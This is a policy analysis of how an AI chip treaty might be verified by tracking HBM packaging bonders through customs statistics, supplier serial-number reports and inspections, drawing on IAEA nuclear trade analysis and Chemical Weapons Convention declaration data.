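Suppose, for illustration, that a country's monthly imports under one customs code normally vary around their expected level with a standard deviation of $20 million. If analysts investigate whenever imports are two standard deviations too high, extra purchases have to reach $40 million in a month, or 20 bonders at $2 million each, to trigger an investigation.

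Using yearly totals smooths out some of the noise. If the months vary independently, the standard deviation of a twelve-month total is $20 million × √12, or about $69 million. The alarm then goes off at $139 million, or 69 machines, which averages fewer than six a month. The yearly test is therefore better at catching a slow build-up, but analysts may have to wait a year for the result.

Both thresholds are too low to detect purchases reliably. A purchase exactly at the threshold sets off the alarm only half the time, because ordinary variation is as likely to lower that period's total as to raise it. A purchase has to be about 3.6 standard deviations to be caught 95% of the time. The months also may not be independent. If a boom or slump affects the whole year, the monthly errors add up instead of cancelling out.

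| Assumption changed | One month | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| None (the example above) | $40 million, 20 machines | $139 million, 69 machines |
| Bonders cost $1.25 million each | $40 million, 32 machines | $139 million, 111 machines |
| Correlation of 0.1 between every pair of months | $40 million, 20 machines | $201 million, 100 machines |
| Alarm must catch 95% of such purchases | $73 million, 36 machines | $253 million, 126 machines |
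| Standard deviation of $100 million | $200 million, 100 machines | $693 million, 346 machines |

The last row is probably the most realistic for China's total packaging-equipment imports, because they fell by about $146 million between September and October 2025. The difference between two independent months has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single month, so if a change of that size is typical, the standard deviation of monthly imports is about $100 million.

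False alarms are also a problem. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single monthly series exceeds the threshold by chance in 2.3% of months, which gives a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Analysts who watched 30 series, covering several codes and supplying countries, should expect about eight false alarms a year. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but larger purchases would then go undetected.

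Narrower series are less noisy. South Korea's exports to the whole world under 8486.40 averaged about $66 million a month in 2023, so a standard deviation of $20 million could be about right for its sales to China, or even too high. The least noisy series are for countries with hardly any packaging industry. If a country's monthly imports normally vary by only $1 million, a single $2 million bonder reaches the threshold. Public statistics would therefore be much better at showing that a new country had started buying advanced packaging machines than at showing that China had added one more packaging line.

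### How many bonders a production line needs

Whether a threshold of 20 or 69 machines is good enough depends on what that many machines could make. According to SemiAnalysis, an advanced TC bonder places roughly 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and costs about $1.25 million, although both figures vary widely with the accuracy required.

Let *T* be the number of dies a bonder places per hour, *t* the share of the year it runs, *n* the number of layers in an HBM stack and *b* the share of stacks that work. One bonder's yearly output of good stacks is

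*S* = 8,760 × *T* × *t* × *b* / *n*

Suppose the machine runs 70% of the time and 70% of the stacks work. At 500 DRAM dies an hour and eight dies per stack, it would make about 268,000 working stacks a year, enough for about 33,500 accelerators that use eight stacks each.

That may be too generous, because stacking thin memory dies accurately can take longer than other TC bonding. The table of bonders needed to make 100,000 accelerators a year therefore includes a slow case, with an assumed rate of 100 dies an hour.

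| Dies placed per hour | 8-layer stacks | 12-layer stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 3 |
| 500 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 (assumed slow case) | 15 | 23 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 1.12 million of which it attributed to China without tracing them to a particular company. A line making 100,000 accelerators a year would add nearly a tenth of that Chinese total annually and would need between 2 and 23 bonders. Only a line using the slowest machines to stack 12 layers would need enough bonders to reach the illustrative monthly threshold of 20, and only if they all arrived in the same month. None of the lines would come near the yearly threshold. Sixty-nine bonders making eight-layer stacks could supply about 460,000 accelerators a year in the slow case and 2.3 million at 500 dies an hour.

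The large memory makers place bigger orders. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Micron order for around 50 bonders, which would supply between 335,000 and 1.7 million accelerators a year on the same assumptions. An order of that size from a new buyer might show up in a narrow monthly series if all the machines arrived together.

Assembling the accelerators takes even fewer machines than stacking their memory. If each accelerator has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, a bonder places ten parts on the interposer, compared with 64 dies for the memory. At 500 placements an hour, one machine could in theory handle 300,000 accelerators a year. Output will be lower where large processors need slow, careful bonding, but a purchase of a few machines would still be too small to notice in any large country's import statistics.

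The calculation also suggests that DRAM dies are easier to count than bonders. With a 70% stacking yield, making 100,000 accelerators a year takes more than nine million working DRAM dies. Those dies have to come from a memory factory, which is large and employs many people. An inspector at a declared factory could compare the number of dies leaving the front end with the number of HBM stacks coming out of packaging. The US rule on HBM shipped to Chinese packaging sites already relies on a similar count.

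Counting machines does not help monitor small stocks of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep it in a declared facility. Each H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so one bonder could stack the memory for 16 of them in two to nine hours. Equipment records could help limit national production, but small clusters would need other checks.

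### How nuclear inspectors use trade data

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has faced much the same problem for decades. Centrifuge parts and pressure gauges cross borders under customs codes that also cover harmless goods.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gets its best trade data from governments rather than from public statistics. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and access, a country reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, and its imports if the agency asks. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) explains that a country must also declare each year where it makes certain sensitive items and on what scale, and that the agency can ask to visit those places. The system therefore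 covers domestic manufacture as well as trade, while customs records cover only trade.

The Annex II equipment list is out of date. It comes from an early version of the nuclear exporters' own control list, according to *States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP)*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A treaty that named today's TC bonders could also become outdated within a few years if memory makers switch to hybrid bonding, so it would need a list that a technical committee could change without renegotiating the treaty.

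Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how analysts compare a country's declarations with UN Comtrade, national statistics and company websites, looking for mismatches in quantities, dates, names and addresses. When something looks odd, the IAEA can write to the government or send inspectors. Analysts regularly monitor some goods, such as uranium and reactor parts, but look into others, such as lasers and pressure transducers (electronic pressure gauges), only case by case. Chip-packaging machines would belong in the second group because they have many ordinary uses.

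#### Matching customs codes to sensitive goods

Researchers have tried to make the statistics more precise. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, describes software that links items on nuclear control lists to customs codes. One item can match several codes, and one code usually covers many items. The paper's main example is a type of pressure transducer that both uranium enrichment plants and chip factories use. It shares code 9026.20 with many kinds of ordinary pressure gauges.

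The analysts use price to identify the controlled transducers. These cost around $1,000, so the analysts keep only monthly trade records with an average price of $800 to $1,200. This leaves a much shorter list of shipments to ask about. The method works best when a record covers only a few items.

The same filter could work reasonably well for TC bonders, though it would only identify records for inspectors to check and couldn't count the machines. If a monthly record showed three machines from Korea at an average of $2 million, they would be far too expensive to be ordinary die bonders, but they could still be some other expensive machine. The filter would also miss three TC bonders recorded together with 50 cheap machines, which would bring down the average price.

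A later project shows how few codes are good enough for regular monitoring. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, estimated the chance that trade under a code is relevant to nuclear activity:

P(nuclear | code) = P(nuclear | listed item) × P(listed item | code)

The first factor on the right is the share of control-list items traded under the code that go to nuclear uses, and the second is the share of all trade under the code that consists of listed items. Experts judged only the order of magnitude of each. Seventeen groups of goods remained, and pressure transducers weren't among them. The researchers rated the relevance of uranium ore, enriched uranium and reactor parts as high, and that of nickel powder and tungsten articles as low.

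The same formula applies to the categories for packaging tools, with AI-relevant tools replacing listed items and AI use replacing nuclear use. If 10% of the machines under China's code for other assembly equipment are AI-relevant, and half of those are used for AI, then 5% of the trade under the code is for AI use. Both percentages are invented, but the code would be a good indicator only if the real ones were very different. Nuclear analysts have an advantage because uranium has its own customs codes.

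Governments could raise the second factor close to 100% by creating a separate code for TC bonders. This wouldn't change the first factor, because the code still wouldn't show what the buyer makes.

*Commodity and country-based views* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the atlas, uses data in which French researchers have already reconciled exporters' and importers' figures. This gives a cleaner picture of world trade, but it removes the mismatches that an inspector would want to see when looking for a missing shipment.

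These data may be better suited to assessing what a country can do than to counting shipments. *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Marinova, Francis and colleagues, 2018) uses trade data to work out what equipment and materials a country can make or import. For chip packaging, the same approach would assess whether a country could plausibly stack HBM at all, which needs far less precision than finding a few extra bonders.

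#### What the agency learned from Libya

In December 2003 Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme became public, along with the international network that had supplied it. Tarvainen (2009) writes in *Unfair Trade* that the IAEA had picked up weak signs of the programme beforehand but hadn't known whether they mattered. In 2004 the agency set up a trade analysis unit, which Tarvainen later headed.

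The unit soon wanted information that countries weren't obliged to provide, especially about exports that governments had refused and suspicious enquiries that companies had turned down. A proposal to ask every member for it failed to win agreement. From 2006 the agency instead asked governments individually, and by the end of 2007 it had contacted about 20. Several began to supply the information in confidence.

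Refused orders don't appear in customs data, but they can reveal that someone is trying to build a production line, and the same would be true of orders for bonders. If three toolmakers each turned down an enquiry from the same unknown company, an analyst who saw all three refusals would learn more than from a year of import totals. Tarvainen warns that a government may not know everything that happens in its free-trade zones, or may itself be running the secret programme. Neither Tarvainen nor Mead gives a figure for how often trade analysis has uncovered undeclared work, so the nuclear experience is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is reliable.

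### Mismatched declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The chemical weapons treaty has the most useful numbers on what happens when two governments report the same trade. Its members must declare each year how much of certain chemicals they traded with each other. Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals can help make weapons but also have industrial uses, while Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, have very few industrial uses.

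The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, compares the exporter's declaration with the importer's. It records a discrepancy if one country declares a quantity above a set threshold and the other declares nothing, or if the two quantities differ by more than the threshold.

| | Trade in 2019 | Trade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals | 1,603 | 1,613 |
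| Transfers above the threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Of these, transfers with discrepancies | 581 (71%) | 567 (70%) |
| Countries involved in the discrepancies | 92 | 89 |

The 2019 figures are from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the 2023 figures are from OPCW (2025). These are official declarations under a treaty that almost every country has joined, yet the declarations for most of the larger transfers still don't match.

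OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) says the most common causes of discrepancies are differences in how countries apply the rules and collect their data, so smuggling isn't the usual explanation. The survey also asks countries how they handle shipments that leave in one year and arrive in the next, a problem that also affects mirror data for chip tools. From January 2017, the 33 most traded chemicals had their own customs codes. Discrepancies were still at about 70% in 2019 and 2023, so better codes don't solve the problem by themselves.

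When most honest trade produces a mismatch, finding one tells an inspector very little. Suppose that one transfer in 1,000 is a real diversion and that diversions always cause a discrepancy. If 70% of honest transfers do too, the chance that a given discrepancy is a diversion is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.70) = 0.0014

That is about one in 700, hardly better than picking a transfer at random.

Declarations of Schedule 1 chemicals match much more often. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both sides had notified and declared 28 of them. If only one honest transfer in 29 caused a mismatch, a discrepancy in the same example would be a diversion about one time in 35. The comparison isn't perfect, because Schedule 1 transfers are few and governments watch them closely, while Schedule 2 and 3 declarations combine a year's trade. But TC bonders look more like Schedule 1 chemicals in number.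 At Hanmi's reported price, memory makers bought about 165 HBM bonders worldwide in the first nine months of 2025, few enough for governments to report each one separately.

A treaty would still have to rely heavily on inspections. In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out 200 industrial inspections among the 5,072 facilities open to them, or about 4%. It found no uncertainties about compliance, but in 108 cases it recommended that the country add information to its declarations. Errors in declarations led to three more visits to plants that turned out not to be open to inspection. Only 76 of the 102 countries that declared their past activities did so on time. A new treaty on AI chips would probably do worse in its first years.

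### Reports from toolmakers

The toolmakers already have most of the information inspectors would want. Hanmi, for example, knows how many TC bonders it has sold in China. For each machine, a supplier could report the model, serial number, buyer, installation site, delivery date and any later service visits.

| Requirement | Public customs data | Confidential supplier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All foreign sellers, but no domestic sales and no list of installed machines | Only participating companies, but including domestic and past sales |
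| Detail | Code, value, weight or number | Model, serial number and site |
| Timeliness | Usually weeks | As fast as the treaty demands |
| Independence | Governments compile them, including the one under inspection | Companies compile them, and they want to keep selling |
| False alarms | Frequent for a large importer | Fewer, mostly paperwork errors |

With serial numbers, inspectors could count machines instead of relying on statistics. A plant should have the machines it started with, plus deliveries, minus removals. Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 bonders, receives 12 and removes 2, so inspectors expect 50 but find 47. Serial numbers identify the missing three, and a service record may show that one of them is back at the manufacturer for repair. Inspectors would then have two machines left to explain, whereas the customs alarm in the earlier example would have needed a discrepancy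 of 69.

Establishing how many TC bonders China already has would be the difficult part of monitoring a treaty. The scenarios for Hanmi's past sales to China ranged from 10 to 100 machines. Until suppliers open their old sales records and inspectors visit the plants, that uncertainty would be larger than anything the yearly alarm is meant to catch. Machines resold second-hand would be the hardest to find.

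Service records would help monitor a treaty. When an engineer repairs a bonder or installs new software, the report records the machine's address that day. A machine that the maker hasn't seen for years is worth asking about, though it may be idle or maintained by the owner's technicians. Service records also help inspectors notice when a machine has moved from its declared site.

Guards or scanners at the plant gates are another option. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving a missile factory and sometimes x-ray them. This kind of monitoring would work better for bonders, which are heavy and need careful transport, than for the chips they help make, which are small and hard to tell apart from the outside.

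Customs data would still be useful if suppliers reported their sales, because a supplier might leave one out. If Korea's customs service recorded $30 million of bonder exports to a country in one month and Korean toolmakers reported only $10 million, inspectors could ask about the $20 million difference. The comparison works best if the customs service shares individual declarations, with the sellers' names, in confidence.

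None of these records shows whether a declared machine is being used to package AI chips. Finding that out would require access to the plant or a count of the chips going in and out.

### Secrecy, consent and Chinese toolmakers

Memory makers would object to supplier reports, and with some reason. From a list of SK hynix's bonders and their delivery dates, Samsung could work out how much HBM its rival planned to make and when. If it also had output figures, Samsung could get a good idea of SK hynix's yield. Chinese companies would also worry that Washington might use the reports to choose targets for new export controls.

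International inspectors keep secrets of this kind. The OPCW still refers to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party" because that country asked not to be named. The IAEA promises confidentiality to governments that share trade information. A body that monitored AI chips could keep the serial numbers secret and tell governments only whether the count matched. But its staff would include people from rival countries, and a single leak could end the suppliers' cooperation.

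Toolmakers' willingness to take part matters most before there is a treaty. Hanmi or Besi could volunteer the information now, but customer contracts may forbid it, and a company that shared its customer list would risk losing orders to one that didn't. A treaty could avoid these problems by making reporting a condition of sale. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, no member could transfer chipmaking equipment without the technical body's authorisation, so a toolmaker that refused to report could not ship its equipment. National governments would collect the reports, as they do under the Additional Protocol, and could fine companies for false ones.

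Chinese toolmakers are a bigger obstacle. When a factory in Hefei buys a bonder from a supplier in Shenyang, the sale appears in neither customs data nor foreign companies' reports. Such sales will make up a growing share of the total as Chinese firms replace foreign machines with domestic ones. A monitoring system that relied on data from Hanmi, ASMPT, Besi and Disco could work well for a year or two and then miss more of the market every year, while its reports still looked complete.

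A treaty could follow the nuclear rules on domestic manufacture. China would declare each factory that makes AI-relevant packaging tools and how many tools it produces, and inspectors could visit to compare serial numbers with the sales records. China would presumably accept this only if other countries opened their toolmakers' plants to the same visits, including Besi's in Malaysia and Hanmi's in Incheon.
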